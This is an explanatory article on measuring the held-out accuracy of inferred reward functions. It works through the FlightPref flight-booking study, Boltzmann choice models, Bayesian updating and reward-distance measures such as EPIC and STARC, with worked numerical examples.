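# Held-out accuracy of inferred rewards: testing whether an agent can choose for a person among options it has not seen

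## What is an inferred reward, and how is it tested on unseen options?

An inferred reward is an estimate of what a person wants, based on evidence such as their choices or statements. Its held-out accuracy is how often the option ranked first by the estimate is also the one the person actually prefers most, measured on new sets of options that were not used to form the estimate.

The usual illustration is an assistant that books flights. At first the customer tells it which flight to book, but later the customer wants it to choose from a list by itself. Lin, Fried and colleagues built a task around this situation in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), and the definition of held-out accuracy below is theirs. The assistant can follow instructions without knowing the customer's reasons, but to choose by itself it needs to know whether the customer took last month's flight because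 it was nonstop or because it left at noon, since those reasons may lead to different flights on a new list.

### Options, features and rewards

An option set is the group of alternatives offered in a single decision. In the flight task, each set has three flights. A feature is a measured property of an option, such as price or number of stops. Dollars, hours and stops are hard to add together, so experimenters first put them on a common scale. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which brought the flight task to language models, describes each flight by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. Price can take 11 evenly spaced values, and number of stops can take three.

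A reward function is a rule that gives each option a number, with a higher number meaning that the person wants the option more. In the flight task the rule is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

reward of an option = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The reward weights represent a person's preferences. A weight of −1 on price describes someone who strongly prefers cheap flights, +1 someone who strongly prefers expensive ones, and 0 someone who does not care. Qiu and colleagues allow five values for each weight (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). With four features, this gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible customers after dropping the one who is indifferent to everything. This is a crude picture of a person, because under a linear reward an extra stop changes the reward by the same amount on a cheap flight as on an expensive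 one, and no choice of weights can express "I only look at the price once it goes above $300".

Every test involves two reward functions. The true reward defines the right answer, and in most experiments the researchers assign it. Lin and colleagues, for instance, gave each paid participant who played the customer a set of weights and asked them to pretend the weights were their own tastes. The inferred reward is the agent's estimate of the true reward. The agent never sees the true weights, only evidence that depends on them.

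### How an agent infers a reward

The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of weights before it has observed the person. Both flight studies mostly use a uniform prior, under which every set of weights is equally likely.

Next the agent needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behavior. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax. It makes the probability of choosing an option grow with the exponential of the option's reward:

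P(option | weights) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options in the set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as a measure of how rational the person is. When β is 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the best option, and in the limit always does. Each choice then lets the agent discard any weights under which another option would have scored higher. Both flight studies use this limit. Lin and colleagues justify it by observing that their customers mostly asked for the flight that was best for them.

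The Boltzmann rule also assumes that the odds between two options depend only on those two options and not on what else is available. According to Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, the rule is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and its core goes back to work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Pitis notes that the assumption fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a customer is equally drawn to a morning flight and an evening flight, so that each has a probability of one half. If the airline adds a second, nearly identical morning flight, the Boltzmann rule gives each of the three flights one third. Its predicted probability of a morning departure rises to two thirds, although the customer doesn't like mornings any more than before.

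With a prior and a choice model in hand, the agent can apply Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choice) = P(choice | weights) × P(weights) ÷ Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities the agent gives to the possible reward functions after seeing the evidence. When the agent sees the next choice, it repeats the calculation with this posterior as the new prior.

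For example, suppose the agent considers only two candidate rewards. Both have a weight of −1 on price, but one has a weight of 0 on stops and the other −0.5. The agent starts with a probability of one half for each and sets β to 5. The customer sees three flights, with (price, stops) values of (0.3, 1.0), (0.6, 0) and (0.9, 0.5), and chooses the second.

- If stops do not matter to the customer, the three rewards are −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9, and the Boltzmann rule gives the middle flight a probability of about 0.18.
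- If stops have a weight of −0.5, the rewards are −0.8, −0.6 and −1.15, and the probability is about 0.70.

The customer's choice is roughly four times as likely under the candidate reward that penalizes stops as under the other, so the posterior is about 0.80 for that candidate and 0.20 for the other.

To act on the posterior, the agent needs a single set of weights. Both flight studies use the posterior mean, which averages the possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In the small case the mean is −1 for price and 0.80 × (−0.5) = −0.4 for stops. Neither candidate has a weight of −0.4, but because the reward is linear, a flight's reward under the mean weights equals its expected reward over all the candidates. The flight that is best under the posterior mean therefore also has the highest expected reward. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) mention this equivalence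 in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* when they restate the flight task. An agent that could also ask the customer a question before booking would still benefit from the whole posterior, because the mean alone does not show how unsure the agent is.

The evidence can take forms other than a click on a flight. In the study by Lin and colleagues, customers typed requests in ordinary English. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behavior as choices from an option set, including correcting a robot's movement or switching it off. Often nobody has written down the option set, so the agent has to assume what it was.

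That assumption can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong set of options, and infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

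### Computing held-out accuracy

For the test, the experimenter generates N new option sets. In each one the experimenter finds the best option under the inferred reward and the best option under the true reward, and checks whether they are the same:

held-out accuracy = number of sets in which both rewards have the same best option ÷ N

Lin and colleagues test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of three flights. Qiu and colleagues test on 100 new sets after each round of interaction and give the assistant no feedback on them, so it cannot learn from the test. If several flights tie for the highest true reward, Qiu and colleagues pick one at random as the right answer.

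Even this simplified world has too many possible sets to test them all. The scale that Qiu and colleagues use allows 3 × 11³ = 3,993 different flights, which can form more than ten billion sets of three. Accuracy therefore has to be estimated from a random sample of sets. For a single customer with a score near 60%, the standard error from sampling is about 5 percentage points with 100 sets and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

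A customer might have true weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops, while an agent has inferred −1 on price and 0 on stops. The agent could infer zero for stops if all the flights it had watched the customer choose among had the same number of stops. Those choices carry no information about stops, so if the agent's prior for that weight is symmetric around zero, its mean estimate stays at zero.

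| Option set | Price | Stops | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.70 | −0.20 (best) |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 (best) | −0.50 |
| One | 0.9 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.35 (best) | −0.10 (best) |
| Two | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.80 |

In set one, the agent chooses the cheapest flight, but the customer would pay more to avoid the stops, so the choice counts as a miss. In set two, the cheapest flight is so much cheaper that the customer wants it despite the stop, so the agent's choice of it counts as a hit. With one hit in two sets, held-out accuracy is 50%.

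The agent is wrong about stops in both sets, but the mistake changes its choice only in set one. With the weights from the earlier small case, −1 and −0.4, it would have scored a hit in both. The score also doesn't reflect how bad a miss is. In set one the customer loses 0.2 of true reward, a loss researchers call regret, and a miss with five times the regret would lower the score by the same amount.

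Market researchers use a similar measure called a "hit rate". They estimate how much consumers value each feature of a product, then report the percentage of held-back choices that the estimates predict correctly (Sawtooth Software, *Glossary of Terms*). *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025) lists it among the standard validation metrics for such studies. A hit rate compares the prediction with what the respondent picked, sometimes carelessly, whereas held-out accuracy in the flight task compares it with the best option under a reward that the experimenters know.

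Work on language models often uses pairs of options, typically two answers to the same question. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) represents each answer as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from the text. It scores a user's inferred weights by the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The reward is still linear, with the numbers in the embedding as its features. Random guessing is right half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three, so scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

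### Three meanings of "held out"

Researchers differ in what they hold out. Lin and colleagues define held-out accuracy as accuracy on new option sets for the same person. The customer's true reward and the features stay the same, and only the flights change.

A study can also hold out people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains reward models that adapt to individual users, divides its users into two equal groups, "seen" and "unseen", and splits each user's data into a training half and a test half. The main training uses only the seen users. Before it is tested on an unseen user, the system adapts to a small number of that person's own comparisons (50 pairs in one of the datasets). *PerSPL* (2026) follows a similar plan and reports accuracy for seen and unseen users separately. A score on unseen users measures how well a method adapts to a new person from a few examples. The test comparisons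 are also new, so such a study holds out both people and comparisons.

Finally, a study can hold out a kind of task. Qiu and colleagues train language models on flight booking and then test them on recommending hotels and shopping for real products. A general skill at working out preferences could carry over to the new tasks, but the weights a person places on flight features cannot, since hotels have different features, such as distance to downtown instead of number of stops.

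An agent can score well on new option sets for the same person without having learned much about that person in particular, because people share many tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* checks for this by scoring each user's held-out pairs a second time, with weights fitted to another user chosen at random. It counts only the difference between the two scores as the gain from personalization.

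## Why test choices instead of comparing reward weights?

Held-out accuracy avoids the problems of two simpler ways to check whether an agent has learned what a customer wants. The first is to see whether the agent booked the flight the customer asked for, but it can do that without learning anything it could use next month. The second, available when the experimenters know the true weights, is to measure how far the inferred weights are from them, but this can rank a worse estimate above a better one. Held-out accuracy loses some information that more elaborate measures keep.

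### Following a request

Suppose a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", an example from Lin and colleagues, and the agent books it. The customer may like JetBlue in general, or may have named the airline only because that was the quickest way to identify a flight they wanted for some other reason. The booking is correct in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Lin and colleagues observe that the flight a customer books and the words they use to request it are separate pieces of evidence. If the JetBlue flight was also the most expensive, the booking alone suggests that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the customer asked for "the JetBlue flight", not "the expensive flight", so they probably chose it for the airline and may still prefer to pay less when all else is equal. Some participants in the study typed requests like "i like the flight that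 is $64", which picks out one flight but reveals little about what they would choose from the next list. Others typed requests like "anything but american", which helps with any list. Even participants who tried to describe all their preferences left the trade-offs unclear, such as how much more they would pay to avoid a stop.

The same problem arises when an agent chooses for itself. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. As long as A is available, the agent picks A and looks reliable. If A disappears, it picks C, the option the user likes least. Tests that include A would never expose the mistake, so a test needs many new option sets with different contents.

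Gleave and colleagues also criticize the usual way of checking a learned reward in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers train a new agent on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. If the agent behaves badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed. A choice among three flights avoids this ambiguity because a program can score all three and take the highest, so a wrong choice must come from the inferred reward.

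### Different weights, same choices

The standard way to compare two sets of weights is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Lin and colleagues report it alongside held-out accuracy because it doesn't depend on which flights are on offer. A smaller distance does not always mean a better estimate.

Take a customer whose true weights are −1 on price and −0.5 on stops, and two agents with different estimates:

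- One agent infers (−0.5, −0.25). The L2 distance to the true weights is 0.56. Both weights are half their true size, so every flight's reward is also halved, and the flights stay in the same order. This agent never errs.
- The other agent infers (−0.7, −0.8). The distance is only 0.42, but this agent treats stops as more important than price, when the customer cares twice as much about price. It picks the wrong flight in about 12% of pairs.

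Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference. Weights that are close together can also produce opposite preferences. For example, (0.01, 0.005) and (−0.01, −0.005) are only about 0.02 apart, but they rank every pair of flights in opposite orders, except those they score equally.

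Some customers in the flight task have different reward weights but always make the same choices. Among the 624 simulated customers of Qiu and colleagues, one has weights of −1 on price and stops, another has −0.5 on both, and neither has any other preferences. These two customers want the same flight from every possible list. The 624 include 80 such pairs. Both flight studies assume that the customer always takes the best flight, so an agent with a uniform prior can at best narrow the possibilities to the pair and give each member a probability of one half. Its posterior mean is then −0.75 on price and stops, which is 0.35 away from the true weights of either customer, but it books correctly for both.

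The size of the weights matters for some purposes. Under the Boltzmann rule, larger weights mean more consistent choices, so an agent that halves the weights and keeps β the same will overestimate how often the customer picks second-best flights. If β is unknown, the agent can infer only the product of β and the weights from the customer's choices. Size would also matter if the agent had to weigh one customer's wishes against another's. When the agent chooses from a list for one customer, only the relative size and direction of the weights matter.

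### From an angle to an accuracy

The 12% comes from a rule about pairs of options. The feature difference between two flights is the first flight's features minus the second's. Since the reward is linear, the customer prefers the first flight when the weights multiplied by the feature difference add up to more than zero.

We can draw the true weights, the inferred weights and the feature difference as arrows from one point, and call the angle between the two weight arrows θ.

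1. The true reward favors the first flight if the feature difference points less than 90 degrees away from the true weights. Otherwise it favors the second.
2. The inferred reward works the same way, with the inferred weights in place of the true ones.
3. The two rewards disagree when the feature difference is within 90 degrees of one weight arrow but not of the other. These directions form two wedges on opposite sides of the point, each θ degrees wide.
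4. If the feature difference is equally likely to point in any direction, it falls in one of the wedges with probability 2θ ÷ 360, which is θ ÷ 180.

This gives the rule:

accuracy on pairs = 1 − (θ ÷ 180 degrees)

The rule does not depend on the length of the arrows. It also holds with more than two features. Two weight arrows always lie in a common plane, and only the part of the feature difference in that plane affects either reward. If the full difference is equally likely to point in any direction, so is that part within the plane.

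For the second agent, the cosine of the angle is the sum of the products of matching weights divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. This is 1.1 ÷ (1.118 × 1.063) = 0.926, so the angle is 22.2 degrees, and 22.2 ÷ 180 is 12.4%. The table shows the results of applying the rule to several estimates, including two from the earlier examples, (−1, 0) and (−1, −0.4).

| Inferred weights (price, stops) | L2 distance from (−1, −0.5) | Angle | Accuracy on pairs |
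|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.4) | 0.10 | 4.8° | 97% |
| (−0.7, −0.8) | 0.42 | 22.2° | 88% |
| (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 26.6° | 85% |
| (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 | 0° | 100% |

An angle of 90 degrees gives 50%, the same as guessing, and an angle of 180 degrees gives zero.

Real option sets only approximate the rule's assumption. If price and stops were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second agent would err on 12.6% of pairs, almost exactly what the rule predicts. But flights with fewer stops often cost more. Suppose that in every pair one flight is cheaper and the other has fewer stops, with all such trade-offs equally likely. The agent's error rate then doubles to about 25%, because the easy pairs, where one flight is better on both price and stops, are gone. The weights are the same in both cases, so a held-out score depends on the kind of option sets used in the test as well as on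 the estimate.

Adding a third flight also makes the task harder. If the features follow independent normal distributions with equal spread, the same agent picks the wrong flight in about 18% of sets of three.

### Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. A reward is identifiable if enough evidence would narrow the possibilities to that one reward, but behavior generally doesn't provide such evidence. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore describes the whole set of rewards under which an observed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is optimal.

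That set always includes a useless reward function that assigns zero to every outcome. It makes all behavior equally good, so the observed behavior counts as optimal. One fix is to require that the observed policy be the only optimal one. This excludes the zero reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online summary of the paper, explains that it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. In the flight task, this happens because weights that explain a customer's choices still explain them after being divided by a million.

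Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an algorithm for choosing among the candidate rewards. It picks the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. It caps the size of the rewards, because otherwise it could widen the margin indefinitely by multiplying them all by a larger number. It can also include a penalty that favors rewards with few nonzero values. These are sensible ways to break ties, but they don't provide evidence about what the person wants.

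A test on new choices treats the leftover candidates differently depending on what they would do:

- The zero reward ties every option, so the agent has to guess and scores no better than chance.
- Correct weights divided by a million still score 100%.
- Weights that fit all the past choices but put the wrong value on some feature lose points whenever that feature decides a new choice.

So an agent can score perfectly while uncertain about the true reward, if all the rewards it considers possible lead to the same choices. When they lead to different choices, the agent is uncertain about a difference the customer would notice.

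### EPIC and STARC

Another response is to keep measuring distance, but define it so that harmless differences don't count. Gleave and colleagues did this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They had in mind longer tasks than choosing a flight, such as steering a robot through a maze, where an agent takes many actions and collects reward along the way.

In such tasks, reward functions can differ in more than the size of their rewards and still lead to the same best behavior. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching a door. A designer might add a small bonus for each step toward the door and an equal penalty for each step away. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonuses and penalties on any route to the door add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started. So the best route stays the same, although the two reward functions look very different.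 Researchers call this change potential shaping.

EPIC compares two rewards in three steps. It first rewrites each reward in a standard form that cancels out any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewritten rewards over a sample of transitions, meaning moves from one state to another. Gleave and colleagues call the source of this sample the coverage distribution. Finally, it converts the correlation into a distance:

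EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exact opposites a distance of 1. This distance is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric, unlike a true metric, allows two different things to be at distance zero, which is appropriate for rewards that lead to the same behavior.

Choosing a flight is a single choice with no sequence of steps to shape, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. If the features are independent and have equal spread, that correlation is the cosine of the angle between the weights, and the distance is the sine of half that angle. The distance is 0 for the agent with the halved weights and 0.19 for the other, so EPIC ranks the two agents correctly, which the L2 distance did not.

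EPIC also comes with a guarantee that a count of hits lacks. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from following the best policy for the inferred reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number below 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and K is larger when the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions the policies make. The bound can be loose, but it applies to environments nobody has tested.

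In one experiment, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods, measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true one, and trained new agents on the learned rewards, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Two of the learned rewards were close to the true reward, with distances of 0.04 and 0.07. In the new maze, agents trained on them had average true returns of −6.3 and −5.0, about as good as the −6.6 from training on the true reward. The other two rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

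The guarantee depends on which transitions the comparison covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward almost everywhere but is higher at one out-of-the-way spot than at the real goal. When they drew transitions from an expert heading straight for the goal, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, because the expert never went near the spot. With transitions from a mixture of expert and random movement, it was about 0.4. But wider coverage can also cause problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike the ones they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate.

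STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues that takes into account how the environment works. Like EPIC, a STARC distance puts each reward in a standard form, divides it by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. The standard form removes shaping and changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Two rewards then have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, whereas EPIC can give such rewards a positive distance.

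Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, relative to the total reward at stake. A large distance guarantees that some change of policy would greatly lower the true reward without lowering the inferred one. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance could give this second guarantee for every environment, because in an environment where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by defining distance for a particular environment. Every STARC distance is also within constant factors of the angle between the two rewards, after each is reduced to the part that affects how policies rank.

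To compare these measures, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments and 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and that of a comparable STARC distance was 0.86. In a simulated robot-arm task too large for exact calculation, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance was about 0.9 for two rewards whose real distance was zero, and only 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward.

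A held-out test only requires knowing which option in each set is best. EPIC requires numerical values of both rewards over a broad sample of transitions. STARC also requires knowing which results follow from which actions, or at least being able to sample them. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest using a stand-in learned from a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a distance measured to it is off by at most 0.05, but someone still has to establish that it is that close.

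### Holdout tasks in market research

Market researchers tested their estimates on unseen choices long before this work on rewards. They use conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each product feature from their responses to product descriptions. They then report hit rates on held-back choices, which they call holdout tasks.

Huber, Wittink and colleagues (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, used such a test in a large national study to compare ways of asking people about their preferences. These included asking people directly how much each feature matters to them, asking which of two products they prefer and how strongly, and asking them to evaluate complete product descriptions (the full-profile method). They scored each method by how often it correctly predicted individuals' choices and by its average error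 in predicting each product's share of all choices.

Combinations of methods consistently predicted the holdout choices better than single methods did, and the most accurate estimates used all three kinds of answers. Full-profile evaluations also predicted choices significantly better when people did the evaluations after the other tasks, which suggests that practice helped. These differences could be measured because every method was tested on the same holdout choices. Comparing weights could not have shown which method was more accurate, because each method produces its own weights and there is no true set to compare them with.

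Judging models by held-out accuracy can favor one that is wrong about how people decide. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models*, a marketing paper, shows that a simple model often predicts individuals' choices better than a more complex one, even when the complex one is correct. The complex model has more numbers to estimate from the same data, and the extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of having the right form.

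Suppose a customer has weights of −1 on price and −0.1 on stops. By the angle rule, an agent that ignores stops chooses wrongly on about 3% of pairs. An agent that correctly takes stops into account, but estimates their weight at −0.7 after seeing a few unrepresentative choices, chooses wrongly on about 16%.

The marketing paper finds that the advantage usually reverses when the aim is to predict market shares, where the true model is much more likely to be the more accurate one. A company forecasting sales and an assistant booking for one customer might therefore do better with different models, even with the same data.

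## What did the flight-booking study find, and what does 59% mean?

Lin and colleagues built a program that estimates a customer's reward weights from typed requests. Its estimates had a held-out accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The program had to learn eight preferences for each customer, and the average includes estimates based on a single short message, which helps explain why the accuracy wasn't higher.

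### The FlightPref game

The requests came from a game called FlightPref. Lin and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly paired them, one as the customer and the other as the assistant. Each pair played six games of six rounds, and the customer had new preferences in each game.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, lists the eight features. Four are price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and how long before the customer's meeting the flight arrives. The other four show whether the airline is American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest. For each game, the researchers picked each feature's weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which allows 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations of weights. Only the player in the customer's role saw the weights.

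In the first round both players saw three flights, and the customer wrote a message describing the one with the highest reward. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either choose one or ask for another message. If the assistant chose wrongly, the customer wrote a message about the right flight.

A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong choice lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. Every 25 points earned a $0.20 bonus. This gave customers a reason to write messages that would help the assistant in later rounds as well as the current one.

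Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games, about three per game. They set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation.

### How the listener model works

The program, which Lin and colleagues call a listener, treats a message as evidence about the weights. For each possible set of weights, it calculates how likely a customer with those weights would be to write that message. The calculation allows for two purposes a customer might have, getting the right flight booked now and describing their tastes for the future:

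P(message | weights) = α × P_action(message | weights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(message | weights)

The calculation has four steps:

1. For the action part, the program finds the flight that would be best under the candidate weights, then estimates how likely the customer would be to use this message to refer to it. The estimate comes from a neural network called the base listener, which takes a message and three flights and gives each flight a probability of being the one the customer means.
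2. For the reward part, a second network, the base speaker, estimates how likely the message is as a description of the candidate weights, whatever flights are on offer.
3. The program mixes the two parts. Lin and colleagues call α the customer's "nearsightedness". At α = 1 the customer cares only about the current booking, and at α = 0 only about describing their preferences. The combined model uses α = 0.5.
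4. Bayes' rule turns the result into a posterior over the weights.

Suppose the customer types "jetblue please" when the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest, and the program considers three types of customer equally likely. The message probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate customer | Action part | Reward part | Mix at α = 0.5 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 59% |
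| Likes cheap flights | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 38% |
| Likes expensive flights | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 4% |

The action part can't distinguish a customer who likes JetBlue from one who likes cheap flights, because both want this flight. The reward part can, since someone who cared about price would probably have mentioned it. But the reward part can't tell a taste for cheap flights from a taste for expensive ones, and only the action part lowers the probability that the customer likes expensive flights. The mixture keeps some information from both parts.

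Lin and colleagues also tested two simpler versions that went directly from the message to the weights, without calculating what else each customer might have said. These scored 53.6% and 52.7%, 5 to 6 points below the full model.

### What the study found

Lin and colleagues computed the held-out accuracy of the program's posterior mean after each message in the 91 evaluation games, using 1,000 random sets each time, and averaged the results over all rounds.

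| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Combined (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Oracle that switches between action-only and reward-only | 62.9% |

The action-only model represents earlier methods, which first identified the action a person was asking for and then inferred the reward from that action. The combined model's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher. Lin and colleagues report this as a 12% improvement because 6.3 is about 12% of the action-only model's 52.8% accuracy.

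The combined model leads the reward-only model by 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of almost 1 point. However, both models were tested on the same games, so a game with unhelpful messages would tend to lower both scores. Lin and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases and compares the two models on each resample, and found the difference statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain is still small, and most of the improvement over the action-only model came from using the customer's words as descriptions of their preferences.

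The two simpler models did well on different messages. The reward-only model had its largest advantage, 52 points, on a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" and went on to praise long stopovers. The action-only model had its largest advantage, 37 points, on "the cheaper the better".

This is why a switching oracle, which in each round uses whichever of the two models has the higher held-out accuracy, can do better than a fixed mixture. A real assistant couldn't switch this way, because it would need the true weights to know which model was more accurate. It would have to judge from the message alone, and it couldn't tell which model to use from a request like "i like the cheap jetblue flight".

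#### More messages

Lin and colleagues tracked held-out accuracy and L2 distance as the number of messages grew, and reported that the combined model's estimates improved consistently. The combined model was significantly more accurate than the action-only model at every stage, though the gap generally narrowed. Its lead over the reward-only model generally grew, and was significant after five or more messages.

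They attribute this to customers tending to mention their strongest preferences, so the first message is very informative but later messages often repeat it. The flight a customer wants is less informative at first, because many different weights would lead to the same choice. But each new set of flights tests a different combination of features, so the choices keep adding information.

For scale, an agent that has learned nothing estimates zero for every weight, which puts it at an L2 distance of about 2 from a typical customer in this task. An agent that has three of the eight weights exactly right and zeros for the rest is still about 1.6 away. Some of the distance doesn't matter, because adding 0.5 to all four airline weights moves the estimate by 1 without changing any choice, as long as every flight belongs to one of the four airlines.

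Part of the remaining error came from misunderstood messages. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates in rounds where the base listener had picked the wrong flight, the combined model's lead over the reward-only model after six messages grew from 2 points to 6. They suggest that a booking site could get a similar benefit by letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

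### Reading a score of 59%

Lin and colleagues' partial-knowledge oracles are a better guide to what 59% means than the idea that the agent has learned 59% of what the customer wants. Each oracle has the exact weights for a few randomly chosen features and treats all values of the other features' weights as equally likely. Its posterior mean for those other weights is zero, so it chooses flights as if those features didn't matter.

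| Features with exact weights (of 8) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% |
| 3 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 64.7% |

The combined model does about as well as an agent that knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest, but it does so with rough estimates of several weights.

We can extend the table with a rough calculation that treats the eight features as independent and equally spread. It gives about 45%, 53%, 59% and 64% for the four oracles, within about 2 points of their reported scores. It gives about 77% for six known features, about 86% for seven, and 100% for all eight. An agent missing only one weight would therefore choose the wrong flight about one time in seven. An agent that scores in the eighties on this task may have learned nearly everything, or it may have small errors in many weights.

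The game's own points offer another way to judge 59%. Counting only the points for each action, choosing without help is better than asking when

25 × p − 100 × (1 − p) > −20

where p is the probability of being right. This holds when p is above 64%. An assistant that always chose for itself and was right 59.1% of the time would lose about 26 points a round, more than the 20 it would lose by asking. If the assistant also earned 25 points for choosing correctly after getting help, it would need to be at least 84% sure before going ahead alone. An assistant could still do well by choosing only when its posterior strongly favors one flight, but the average score doesn't show how often that happens.

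When the customer has just written a message about a set of flights, the study's base listener picks the right one 74% of the time. For a request like "jetblue one", that mostly means finding the JetBlue flight. The 59.1% held-out accuracy is measured on sets for which the customer has given no instructions, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the program forgets or fails to generalize.

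### Sampling error and luck

With 1,000 random test sets, the score of a single estimate has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. If each round had its own random sets, averaging just 91 rounds would reduce this error to less than 0.2 points. The reported standard error of the study's average is 0.96 points, so nearly all of it must come from differences between customers and between messages. Collecting more games would therefore make the average more precise, but testing each estimate on more flights would barely help.

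Several rounds can come from the same game, with the same customer and the same earlier messages, so they aren't independent. Even a standard error of 0.96 may be too small if it was calculated as though they were.

Lin and colleagues say that high held-out accuracy is "significantly more difficult" to achieve than high accuracy on a single choice among three flights. But if the single set is also random, the expected score is the same. An agent that picks the right flight in 59% of all sets has a 59% chance of being right on a randomly chosen set, and averaging over 1,000 sets doesn't change the expected score.

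A larger test does make it harder to score high by luck. An agent that has learned nothing about the customer gets a perfect score on a single set one time in three. On 1,000 sets, its expected score is 33.3% with a standard error of 1.5 points, so it would almost never reach even 40%.

This matters for comparing the program with people. To keep data collection manageable, Lin and colleagues tested the human assistants on only one unseen set at a time, the next one in the game. Averaged over 91 games with one choice each, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The human assistants could also ask for help when unsure, so their success rate when they did choose would come from the rounds where they felt most confident. The program had to choose in every test set.

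### The effect of testing on the best games

The 91 evaluation games are the top 11% by score. Lin and colleagues chose them because the players in them communicated most effectively. This is reasonable for a test of language understanding, since no program can recover preferences that the customer failed to express. But the same program would probably score below 59.1% with typical customers, whose messages are less clear.

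The selection may also favor some models over others. Assistants scored well when they chose correctly without asking for more messages, which is easier if the customer describes their general tastes early. The best games therefore probably contain more of these descriptions, which help the reward-only and combined models most. The action-only model might be closer behind on ordinary games. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a random sample of games, so the size of either effect is unknown.

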